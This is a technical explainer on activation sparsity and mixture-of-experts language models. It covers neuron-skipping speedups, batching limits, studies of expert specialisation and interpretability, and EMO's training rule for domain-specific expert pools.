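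The rest of the model limits the gain further. Feed-forward layers hold about 65% of this model's weights, so if running time were proportional to the number of weights used, the whole model would run 1.9 times as fast. Even if the feed-forward layers took no time, the attention layers and other parts would limit the speedup to about 2.9 times. SparseQwen2-7B gained more because its feed-forward layers are wider and its attention layers smaller.

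The measured speedup of 1.64 is lower still, partly because the selected neurons are scattered through memory instead of stored in the regular blocks that suit graphics processors. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that official software for sparse operations often runs slower than dense multiplication, even though it does far less arithmetic.

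Serbin and colleagues measured this effect separately by timing one feed-forward layer of TurboSparse-Mistral without the predictor. The Ascend 310P3 is a Huawei chip for smaller devices.

| Neurons skipped | Speedup if time followed arithmetic | RTX 3090 | Ascend 310P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.29 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 3.44 | 3.10 |
| 95% | 20.00 | 4.92 | 22.85 |

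On the Nvidia card, running time falls in proportion to the arithmetic until about half the neurons are skipped. After that, fixed overheads such as starting each operation and checking which neurons to skip probably matter more. On the Huawei chip, gathering the selected weights takes more time than skipping 20% of them saves. At very high sparsity, the same chip speeds up more than expected because nearly all the weights it needs are in its fast cache. A complete model rarely reaches 95% sparsity in every layer, so generating a whole response does not get the same large speedup.

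Szatkowski and colleagues put the practical limit on speedup from methods of this kind at about 1.3 to 1.5 times, though SVDP exceeds it with models specially trained for sparsity. They contrast this with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Speculative decoding can make a model up to four times as fast without changing its output. The two techniques are hard to combine fully, because checking several tokens together means loading every neuron needed for any of them.

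### What happens when many tokens run together

Companies usually process requests from many users as a batch. The computer fetches each weight once and applies it to every token in the batch, which makes dense models much more efficient to run. It can skip fetching a neuron's weights only if that neuron is inactive for every token in the batch.

If each token uses a share $q$ of the neurons, chosen independently, then one token leaves a given neuron unused with probability $1-q$. A batch of $B$ tokens leaves it unused with probability $(1-q)^B$, so the share of neurons that the batch uses is

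$$1-(1-q)^B.$$

| Tokens in the batch | Each token uses 10% | Each token uses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 34% | 94% |
| 8 | 57% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 32 | 97% | nearly 100% |

A batch of 32 tokens needs about 97% of the neurons, even though each token skips 90%. In a typical gated model, where each token may need half the neurons, a batch of four tokens removes most of the saving.

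A long prompt causes the same problem for a single user, because the model processes many of its tokens at once. SVDP skips neurons only while the model generates text, not while it processes the prompt. Chen and colleagues timed WiSparse with a five-token prompt, so their result is weak evidence about its speed when summarising a long document.

A real batch uses fewer neurons than the formula predicts, because tokens do not activate neurons independently. Some neurons fire for a large share of all tokens, and similar tokens tend to activate similar neurons. *Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) measured this in OPT-66B, an older ReLU model from Meta. The early layers stayed sparse even in large batches, because each token used less than 1% of their neurons. In the deeper layers, the batch used a much larger share.

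### How clusters could help

If similar tokens shared a cluster of neurons, the computer could fetch that cluster once for all of them. The savings depend on how much of their neuron use overlaps. The following examples use 32 tokens, each needing about 10% of the neurons. In the rows for partial sharing, each token uses 5% of the neurons because of its topic and another 5% chosen independently.

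| How the tokens share neurons | Share of neurons the batch uses |
|---|---|
| No sharing beyond chance | 97% |
| Four topics, half of each token's neurons shared | 84% |
| One topic, half of each token's neurons shared | 82% |
| Four topics, all neurons shared within a topic | 34% |
| One topic, all neurons shared | 10% |

Partial sharing helps surprisingly little. Even if the computer sorts requests so that all 32 tokens concern one topic, the neurons selected separately for each token soon cover most of the layer. For sharing to help much, clusters would have to contain nearly all the neurons used for a token, and evidence from trained dense models does not suggest that they do. Han and colleagues found that the neurons most important to two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 13%, although their method excluded neurons that contribute equally to different answers.

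*Herd*, a system by An, Chen and colleagues, groups requests with similar patterns of active neurons before deciding which neurons to skip. However, Shrestha and colleagues note that it works with batches of at most four requests, and that similar requests are hard to find quickly when users send unrelated questions.

All tokens that a router sends to one expert use exactly the same neurons, so the computer can process them together in a regular block. According to Serbin and colleagues, this makes experts a better choice than single neurons for large batches. The drawback is the loss of accuracy that Zhao and colleagues saw when they skipped neurons in blocks.

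### Other ways to save time in large batches

Shrestha and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by instead skipping some of the heads that make up attention layers. Each head separately looks up information in the earlier text. Each request has its own stored text, so skipping a head for one request saves work regardless of which heads the other requests need.

On Nvidia A100 processors, with 30% of its attention heads active, OPT-66B generated text up to 2.2 times as fast in large batches using this method. In the gated Llama models, the method skipped no feed-forward neurons because skipping them offered little benefit. LLaMA-2-7B still ran up to 1.85 times as fast and LLaMA 3.1 70B up to 1.51 times. Average accuracy fell by one or two points, but LLaMA-2-7B's score on MMLU fell from 45.8 to 38.1 when the prompt included five examples.

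Cetin and colleagues also focused on feed-forward neurons, but trained their gated ReLU models to use very few of them by adding an L1 penalty on the activations. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the average number of active neurons per layer from 911 to fewer than 30, out of 5,632. This leaves so little arithmetic that processing each token's neurons separately still saves time, despite the irregular memory access.

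On Nvidia H100 processors, the largest model tested, with 2 billion parameters, processed full texts of 2,048 tokens 20.5% faster than a comparable ordinary model. Its average accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 49.1% for the ordinary model. The speedup is small for a model that skips over 99% of its neurons, because the computer still calculates every gate and runs the attention layers in full. The models are also small and were trained on at most 40 billion tokens, so the accuracy result may not hold for current large models.

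Their model activated the fewest neurons for predictable fragments, such as parts of web addresses, and the most for informative words, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". The number of active neurons may therefore roughly indicate how much new information a token brings, but not what the model does with that information.

### Use in released models and serving software

Some released models now have the sparse activations needed for skipping neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues report that Gemma 3n, a Google model for phones and other small devices, has layers designed for activation sparsity. *BitSparse* (2026) found that about 92% of feed-forward activations in Nvidia's Nemotron-H are zero. BitSparse uses these zeros to store activations in less memory during training, not to skip neurons when the model runs.

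Skipping has also worked in vLLM, a program that companies widely use to serve models. Serbin and colleagues ran SVDP in it, but had to write their own code for the sparse layers. Cetin and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that earlier attempts to gain speed from this kind of sparsity had "yet to see practical adoption", which they attributed partly to the unusual training those methods required.

The measurements suggest that skipping neurons helps more on phones and personal computers than in data centres. A personal device usually serves one user at a time, so it doesn't have to read a neuron from memory if the current token doesn't need it. A data centre would have to give up large batches to get the same benefit, and would probably lose more speed that way than it gained by skipping neurons.

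## What the experts of existing mixture-of-experts models specialise in

Many leading language models need no conversion, because their developers train them as mixtures of experts from the start. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Gemini and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 as examples. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each layer and runs four of them for each token. Both proposed uses of modular structure would benefit if each expert specialised in a subject, such as medicine or French.

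### Why similar tokens go to the same experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain specialisation by the way a router works. The router scores the experts by multiplying a token's vector $h$, also called its hidden state, by a matrix $P$ with one row per expert. For two tokens $i$ and $j$, Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert Ph_i-Ph_j\rVert\le\lVert P\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h_i-h_j)\rVert+\text{a remainder},$$

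where $\Pi$ keeps only the main directions in which hidden states vary. The remainder is small if most of the variation lies in those directions. Two tokens with similar hidden states must then get similar scores, so they usually go to the same experts.

Measurements on web text in five models agreed with this. But tokens with different hidden states sometimes got similar scores too, because the router loses information when it reduces the thousands of numbers in a hidden state to a few dozen scores. The paper's summary calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but these measurements support only "sufficient".

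On this account, experts specialise in whatever separates the hidden states. That can include the subject of a text, its grammar, the token itself or what the model is about to write. In the first layer, gpt-oss-20b routed the word "apple" to much the same experts whether the text was about everyday life or programming. In later layers, where hidden states depend more on context, the experts differed more between the two kinds of text.

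Load balancing complicates expert specialisation. The hidden states of different tokens often share a large component, which favours the same experts for every token. For example, three tokens might have vectors with the same first number and differ only in the second.

| Token | Unbalanced: expert A (1, 1) | Unbalanced: expert B (0, −1) | Balanced: expert A (0.5, 1) | Balanced: expert B (0.5, −1) |
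|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 11 | −1 | 6 | 4 |
| (10, 0.8) | 10.8 | −0.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| (10, −1) | 9 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Without balancing, the router chooses expert A every time. In the balanced router, the shared number adds 5 to both scores, so only the second number affects the choice. Wang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a load-balancing loss pushes a router towards this arrangement. The router of gpt-oss-20b does give little weight to the shared direction in deep layers. Wang and colleagues did not see this in two models that balance their experts without such a loss, although those models also differ in other ways.

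### How small batches scatter a topic

The part that tokens share depends on the batch. In a batch of chemistry papers, the signal for chemistry is common to most tokens, so the penalty pushes the router to ignore it. Wang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for an earlier result from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out that most open-source training software calculates the load-balancing loss separately for each micro-batch, the few texts that one processor handles at a time. These texts often come from a single source.

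Suppose a layer has two experts, and the router sends all code to the first and all French to the second. One micro-batch contains only code and another only French. If the loss is calculated separately for each micro-batch, it is 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2 for each, the highest possible value. Calculating it over both together gives the same routing a loss of 2 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 1, the lowest possible value.

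Qiu and colleagues therefore combined the counts from many processors. In a model with 15 billion weights, balancing over 512 text sequences instead of 16 lowered perplexity from 5.78 to 5.60 and raised the score on school mathematics problems from 48.1 to 54.3. Broader balancing also made the experts more specialised. With micro-batch balancing, no expert ran for more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics, but with broader balancing many ran for over 20% of the mathematics tokens. To test whether the variety or the number of tokens mattered, they calculated the balancing loss on a random sample from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. This gave nearly the full benefit, so the improvement came mostly from the variety of tokens.

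Falke and colleagues confirmed the effect in small models trained on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Each model had 32 experts and used four for each token, so every language could have its own four. Across 98 configurations, the amount of text over which expert use was balanced mattered more than the balancing method.

A hand-built router performed worst when it sorted every token by language. It performed best, beating every learned router, when it sorted only the half of tokens most typical of one language and left the model to route the rest, such as digits and punctuation. Some separation by domain therefore helps a model predict text, but complete separation does not. In a larger model with 9.6 billion weights, broader balancing again reduced the prediction error, with the largest gains on specialised text such as mathematics and scientific papers.

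Weak domain specialisation therefore results partly from training choices. EMO, a language model pretrained so that its experts group by domain, goes further in changing those choices.

### Whether the same problem uses the same experts

If experts held particular kinds of knowledge, two solutions to the same problem should use mostly the same experts. Wang and colleagues measured which experts in three mixture-of-experts models processed solutions that 60 models had written to 30 contest mathematics problems. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the work. They then calculated the overlap between lists in the same way Han and colleagues had for neurons.

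The lists of experts for different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60%, which means that two lists of equal length shared three quarters of their experts. The overlap was about the same for one model's solutions to different problems, and far higher only for one model's repeated attempts at the same problem. The way a model writes therefore affects the choice of experts about as much as the problem does. This is evidence against experts that specialise in particular problems, but every problem was mathematical, so there could still be experts that specialise in mathematics in general.

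The experts a model uses to read a prompt also poorly predict which experts it will use to answer. Wang and colleagues gave a model called Ling-mini pairs of related prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. The model used almost the same experts to read both prompts in each pair. During the answers, the overlap stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and nothing in the routing of the prompts predicted which.

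In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the ones the model used most on a single paragraph. The error in predicting prompts rose by less than 10%, but the error on answers rose substantially. Deleting the experts that the model does not use on prompts would therefore damage its answers. ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning first, showed no comparable effect. The researchers suspect that the effect comes from the standard phrases with which gpt-oss-20b begins its responses.

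### One domain or many unrelated ones

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) compares two hypotheses about what an expert does. The number of narrow subjects that text covers, which the paper calls micro-domains, far exceeds the number of experts in a layer, so each expert must handle several. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert handles related micro-domains, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, it handles largely unrelated ones.

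One argument for the second arrangement is that it reduces interference. A network can use the same neurons for two purposes if it rarely needs both at once. Few tokens involve both injuries and electronic components, so one expert can process both subjects with little confusion. An expert that used the same neurons for anatomy and disease would often mix them up, because many tokens involve both. Balancing over small batches has a similar effect, because it spreads closely related tokens across many experts. Lasy and colleagues did not train models to test either argument.

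They did test which hypothesis fits two existing models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, a research model that runs eight of its 64 experts for each token. Using sparse autoencoders, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. A language model described every feature in words, and software sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single domain, all 20 of its features would fall into one cluster. If the features were random and the clusters equal in size, they would fall into an average of

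$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6\text{ clusters}.$$

The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. The experts are thus more coherent than chance but closer to a random collection than to a single domain. These numbers depend on the clusters. Fifty clusters may divide medicine into several parts, so even a true medical expert could score above 1. But clusters of unequal size would lower the chance figure and make the experts look more random. Assigning the same features to the experts at random would give a better baseline.

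One expert in gpt-oss-20b, for example, responds to words for bruises and other injuries, to code and scientific notation, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes.

Lasy and colleagues also ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including GitHub and the scientific archive ArXiv, through gpt-oss-20b. A few experts strongly preferred one source, but most received a mix of sources close to that of the whole sample. This is evidence that most experts don't specialise in broad subjects that match the sources, but they could still specialise in another kind of category, such as grammar.

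### Evidence for specialised experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more optimistic. They first looked for single neurons that recognise concepts, using 58 concepts from grammar, code, LaTeX (a typesetting language for scientific papers) and ordinary text. Across 12 models, the best neuron in a mixture of experts was usually more reliable than the best neuron in a dense model. OLMoE beat the dense OLMo-7B even though both have about 7 billion weights in total, so size alone does not explain the difference. However, the test used only tokens that the router had already sent to an expert, so some of the neurons' apparent reliability may come from the router's sorting. inneratom-ai raised the same problem about neurons inside experts.

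Next, they labelled whole experts. They measured an expert's effect on a token as the length of its output vector times the router's weight for that expert. A language model read the 20 passages where an expert had its largest effects and wrote a one-sentence label. They then used the model again to test the label on ten passages where the expert was active and ten where it was not. Most labels scored above 0.8 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of active passages that the label identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. Calling every passage active would score 0.67.

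The labels described narrow tasks more often than broad subjects. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes the names of chemicals. Some labels were closer to broad subjects, such as one for an expert in patents and legal documents. Herbst and colleagues also found that experts in late layers differed more when their output words were sorted into 5,000 fine categories instead of ten broad ones. This is weaker evidence of narrow specialisation, because finer categories tend to reveal larger differences in any data.

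They then used the labels to write new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. Since OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, this mostly just shows that the expert ran. But in 80% of cases, the expert did not run on sentences written for other experts, so the labels help predict when an expert will be active.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they examined different tokens. Herbst and colleagues looked at the passages where an expert has its largest effect, while Lasy and colleagues looked at everything the router sends to it. An expert can have many uses besides its most obvious one. When Lasy and colleagues applied Herbst and colleagues' method to a wider range of passages, 19% of the OLMoE labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

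Other studies have found experts that matter for particular domains or behaviours. Lasy and colleagues cite work showing that a model can lose half its experts and still write code nearly as well, that some experts are used more for certain languages, and that switching off a few experts can turn a model's safety refusals on or off. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes growing evidence that experts specialise by function or meaning. However, Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert used for Spanish may also have many other uses.

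Some experts are also active almost everywhere. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls such a group a "standing committee". According to Wang and colleagues, this and related studies agree that a small group of experts does most of the processing in every domain, while some of the others respond to particular domains. This unplanned committee resembles the shared experts that Dai and colleagues added deliberately.

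### Models designed to be readable

If ordinary training does not produce readable parts, designers can try to build them in. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, concentrated on the neurons inside the experts. Their model, MoE-X, uses ReLU to keep most neurons silent, and its router prefers experts in which few neurons are likely to fire. The router estimates this number from the averages and spreads of an expert's weights, without computing the neurons. For an expert with $D$ neurons, the estimate is

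$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the estimated mean and spread of the neurons' inputs for that token, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With 2,048 neurons, a ratio of 0 predicts that 1,024 will fire and a ratio of −1 predicts about 325, so the router would choose the second expert.

Yang and colleagues tested the design on models trained to predict chess moves, because the neurons can be checked against the actual board. "Coverage" measures how well the best single neuron tracks each property of the board, and "reconstruction" measures how well the whole board can be recovered from the neurons together. All the models had the same number of active parameters.

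| Chess model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model (GPT-2 design) | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| MoE-X | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Monet, better version | 0.31 | 0.53 |

MoE-X hardly improved coverage over an ordinary mixture. Its gain in reconstruction came mostly from ReLU, since it still scored 0.83 with a standard router. Both mixtures also had four times as many neurons in total as the dense model, which makes it easier to find a good neuron.

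The language versions of MoE-X had 180 million and 555 million active parameters. On web text, the small model had a perplexity of 19.4, worse than the 18.4 of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same size, while the medium model had 14.8, better than its counterpart's 15.4. The design therefore did not consistently worsen perplexity at this scale. Descriptions of MoE-X's neurons were about as accurate as descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in the small model, and more accurate in the medium one. These results concern neurons and do not show that each of the eight experts has a clear role.

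*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and uses so many experts, 262,144 in every layer, that each can be narrow. Storing them all separately would take far too much memory, so the model builds each expert by combining one of 512 first parts with one of 512 second parts. The models had 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters. On eight benchmarks, the better of the two versions averaged 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points below dense models of similar size, and the other averaged 1.7 to 2.1 points below.

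Some of the experts have clear subjects, such as US states or chemical formulas. One responds to "Bay" in place names and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". Park and colleagues also ran a stronger test by removing experts. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on code, they deleted the experts associated with one programming language at a time and measured how many problems the model could solve within 100 attempts at each.

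| Experts removed for | Loss in that language (points) | Average loss in five other languages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.6 | 1.1 |
| C++ | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| Java | 20.4 | 1.8 |
| JavaScript | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Lua | 15.7 | 0.6 |
| PHP | 26.6 | 1.1 |

By this test, the groups of experts are modules for programming languages. The results for school and professional subjects were weaker. Removing a subject's experts lowered accuracy on that subject by 2.7 points on average, and usually changed accuracy on other subjects by less than one point. But models of this size scored only about 35% where guessing gives 25%, so they had little accuracy above chance to lose. Park and colleagues found no experts in OLMoE that met their criterion for specialisation.

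Monet's poor result in the chess test does not contradict this, because Yang and colleagues scored the model's neurons, while Park and colleagues designed its experts to be readable. The two evaluations show how much a claim of interpretability depends on which part of the model is tested.

### Describing an expert by its many uses

An expert with no single subject can still have an accurate description, but it has to be a list. RouterInterp, the method Lasy and colleagues' paper is named after, builds such lists from the 45 features most important to each expert's selection. For every feature, it gives a language model passages where the expert ran and passages where the feature was present but the expert did not run. The language model then writes one description that covers all the distinct uses.

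Another language model used each description to judge 100 new passages, 15 of which contained tokens sent to that expert. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Prediction based on | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every passage active | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels made by Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

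RouterInterp clearly does best, but its score of 0.49 leaves much of the routing unexplained. In gpt-oss-20b, experts were active on fewer than half of the passages where their descriptions predicted they would be. Lengthening the lists from 25 to 45 features raised the score by only about 0.03. The method also relies on sparse autoencoders, so it still requires the computation that Herbst and colleagues hoped experts would make unnecessary.

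A router can save computation without producing categories that people would recognise. Training rewards it for helping to predict text and for keeping all the experts in use, and an expert that handles text about both bruises and diodes can serve both goals. Interpretable experts do not necessarily save computation either. Monet's experts are narrow, but it computes all their parts for every token and uses the router only to weight the results.

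Lasy and colleagues suggest that combinations of experts, or the paths that tokens take through the layers, may be easier to interpret than single experts. A layer that selects four of its 32 experts for each token has 35,960 possible combinations, and a token passes through a different combination in each layer. Han and colleagues found that task-specific neurons in dense models are spread through layers that serve every domain, so the neurons for one kind of task may also be spread across several experts. Removing a combination and measuring which complete answers get worse would test whether that combination has a distinct function.

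## Training a model so that each domain uses few experts

A mixture of experts saves computation, but the computer must still hold every expert in memory. *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, needs about 1,500 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Even at one byte per weight, it takes 16 Nvidia H800 processors. In a talk at the ICLR 2026 conference, *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*, Min argued that such models are becoming hard to use or fine-tune without extensive computing infrastructure.

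If a task needed only a small, fixed group of experts, a user could load that group and leave the rest on disk. Ordinary training does not reliably produce such groups, since most experts handle a mixture of subjects. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed the training rule to encourage these groups to form.

### One pool of experts for each document

Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so during training the router chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. The only extra information this method needs is where each document begins and ends, so nobody has to label the subjects.

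Let $p_t(i)$ be the probability that the router gives expert $i$ for token $t$. The router averages these probabilities over the document's $T$ tokens and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages. This is the pool $\mathcal D$:

$$\mathcal D=\operatorname{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right)$$

It then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the remaining ones so that they add up to one:

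$$\hat p_t(i)=\frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal D}p_t(j)}\quad\text{for } i\in\mathcal D$$

The model runs each token through the experts with the highest rescaled probabilities, along with a shared expert. The following example has a three-word document, four experts, a pool of two experts, and one active expert per token.

| Token | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Ordinary choice | Choice within the pool |
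|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.55 | D | B |
| acid | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | A | A |
| dissolves | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | A | A |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.23 | | |

Experts A and B have the highest averages, so they form the pool. An ordinary router would send "The" to expert D, which might handle articles in every kind of text. Under the new rule, "The" goes to expert B with a rescaled probability of 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. This trains expert B on the ordinary words in chemistry texts as well as the technical ones, which is necessary for the chemistry experts to work without the others.

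The pool size $d$ controls how strict the rule is. If it equals the number of active experts, every token in a document uses the same experts. If it equals the total number of experts, the rule has no effect. Wang, Bhagia and Min found that a model trained with one pool size worked well only with about that many experts, so they drew a new size at random for each document, anywhere from the number of active experts to the full set. The table shows the effect on MMLU scores in smaller training runs, for different numbers of experts available to the finished model.

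| Pool size in training | 8 experts | 16 | 32 | 64 | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

The rule would conflict with a load-balancing loss calculated over only a few documents, because that loss tends to spread tokens on one subject across many experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore balanced expert use across the documents on many processors. A chemistry document can then use only its own pool of experts while documents on other subjects use the others. Training was also more stable this way.

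### Scores with all the experts

The main model has 14 billion weights, about 1 billion of which are active for each token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and eight experts run for each token. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion while gradually lowering the learning rate. They also trained a standard mixture of experts with the same design on the same data. Ai2 announced in *EMO* (2026) that both models and the training code are public.

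The table compares the two models with all their experts available. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K is a set of school math word problems.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores lower than the standard model on four of the five measures, although Wang, Bhagia and Min describe it as matching. The largest gaps are on written answers and GSM8K, almost two points each. Among the smaller models, trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO also scored lower on the same four measures. The rule therefore probably lowers performance slightly when all the experts are available.

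### Scores and memory with a few experts

To build a smaller model for a subject, Wang, Bhagia and Min ran sample questions through EMO, ranked the experts in each layer by their average routing probability and deleted the lowest-ranked. They repeated this for each of 16 subject areas in MMLU and 13 in MMLU-Pro, and averaged the results.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of the memory saved. Going from 8 active experts to all 128 adds 13 billion weights, so each expert has about 108 million across all the layers, which leaves about 130 million for the rest of the model. These totals are rounded, so the smaller models might need up to about a gigabyte more than the table shows.

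| Experts kept | Memory at two bytes per weight | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 28 GB | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 14 GB | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 7 GB | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 4 GB | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 2 GB | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min report that EMO loses about 1 percentage point with 25% of the experts and 3 points with 12.5%, while the standard model loses about 10 and 15 points. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a 15-point drop on that test would leave the standard model close to guessing. EMO with 16 experts loses 2.9 points on MMLU, or 16% of its advantage over guessing.

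The difference also showed in written answers. In one GSM8K problem, Tom gets four $15 car washes a month, and the model must work out what he pays in a year. With 32 experts, EMO correctly answered $720, while the standard model answered $60, the cost of one month. With eight experts, EMO also answered $60, but the standard model produced a meaningless string of numbers.

Choosing the experts with a single sample prompt worked about as well as using the full set, although each prompt included five or eight worked examples. The choice matters, because randomly chosen experts soon performed no better than guessing as their number fell.

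The saving also holds when many users share the model, as long as they all ask about the same subject. Contextual sparsity loses most of its benefit in large batches because different tokens need different neurons, but here every token uses the same reduced set of experts. The model still runs eight experts for each token, so the amount of arithmetic does not decrease, and Wang, Bhagia and Min did not report running times.

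### Comparing the smaller models with alternatives

A user who needs only a 32-expert model could train one from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained two such small models for comparison, a standard model with 32 experts and a dense model about the size of eight experts, each on 130 billion tokens. After the same amount of training, the 32-expert and eight-expert parts of EMO matched or beat them. On GSM8K, EMO with eight experts scored nearly twice as high as the dense model.

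These averages favour EMO in one respect, because it used a different set of experts for each subject, whereas the 32-expert model used one set for all of them. In the category "other", which mixes unrelated questions, EMO's smaller sets did worse than the models trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min excluded this category from their averages because it is not a specific domain. They regard EMO's poorer result there as evidence that its abilities are localised. The result also means that training a small model is the better way to get a small general assistant.

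A well-trained small model is also a better choice today for most specific subjects. Zhao and colleagues measured an MMLU score of 60.9 for the dense Qwen2.5-1.5B, while EMO with 16 experts scores 39.9 and keeps more weights in memory than Qwen. The test settings differ and Qwen had much more training, so the comparison does not count against the rule itself. But the method's practical value depends on applying it to a stronger model.

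### What the groups of experts have in common

Wang, Bhagia and Min sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, then labelled the clusters. In the standard model, the labels were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions, definite articles and proper names. In EMO, they included health, news reporting, US politics, and reviews of films and music.

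In EMO, most tokens of a health article fall into the health cluster. In the standard model, the article's largest cluster is one for possessives and definite articles, which also contains tokens from texts on every subject. Some of this contrast follows from the rule, which forces a document's tokens to share a pool of experts. The rule does not force two health articles to use the same pool, so agreement between documents is better evidence that domains emerged.

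In a second test of this agreement, Wang, Bhagia and Min used 20 million web documents, each already labeled with one of 24 subjects. They averaged the use of each expert within a subject and compared the averages by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern of use. Most pairs of subjects scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, and related subjects had more similar patterns. The separation was clearest in later layers and weak in early ones.

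EMO also has a separate cluster for the first token of every document, when the router has no context. The router usually settles on a pattern of experts at the second token and often keeps it for the rest of the document.

### Adding the rule late and retraining part of a model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so Wang, Bhagia and Min also tried taking the standard model after 1 trillion tokens and applying the rule only during the final 50 billion.

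| Experts kept | MMLU, rule added late | MMLU, rule throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.3 | 42.8 |
| 32 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| 16 | 35.4 | 39.9 |
| 8 | 32.1 | 36.1 |

Late training lost 3.5 points with 32 experts and 6.9 with 16. These losses are two to three times EMO's, but well under the losses of about 10 and 15 points without the rule. So about 5% more training provided much of the benefit, which is encouraging for developers who already have a large model. A longer final stage might close more of the gap, but Wang, Bhagia and Min have not tested one.

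They also ran a preliminary test of updating a model in parts. They fine-tuned a 32-expert subset by itself, then used it to replace the corresponding experts in the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the subset alone. They do not say whether the full model got worse at other subjects, which matters because the other experts had no chance to adjust.

### ModuleFormer's earlier attempt

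The closest earlier method came from Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, who also wanted modular structure to emerge without labels. They replaced the usual load-balancing loss with one based on entropy, a measure of how evenly probabilities are spread. If $H(m)$ is the entropy of expert use across all tokens, and $H(m\mid x)$ is the entropy of the router's choice for token $x$, the loss is

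$$L=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}H(m\mid x)-H(m),$$

where $|X|$ is the number of tokens. With four experts, the lowest possible value is $-\ln 4\approx-1.39$. The router reaches it by making a definite choice for every token while using all four experts equally overall. Sending every token to one expert gives 0, and so does spreading every token evenly over all four.

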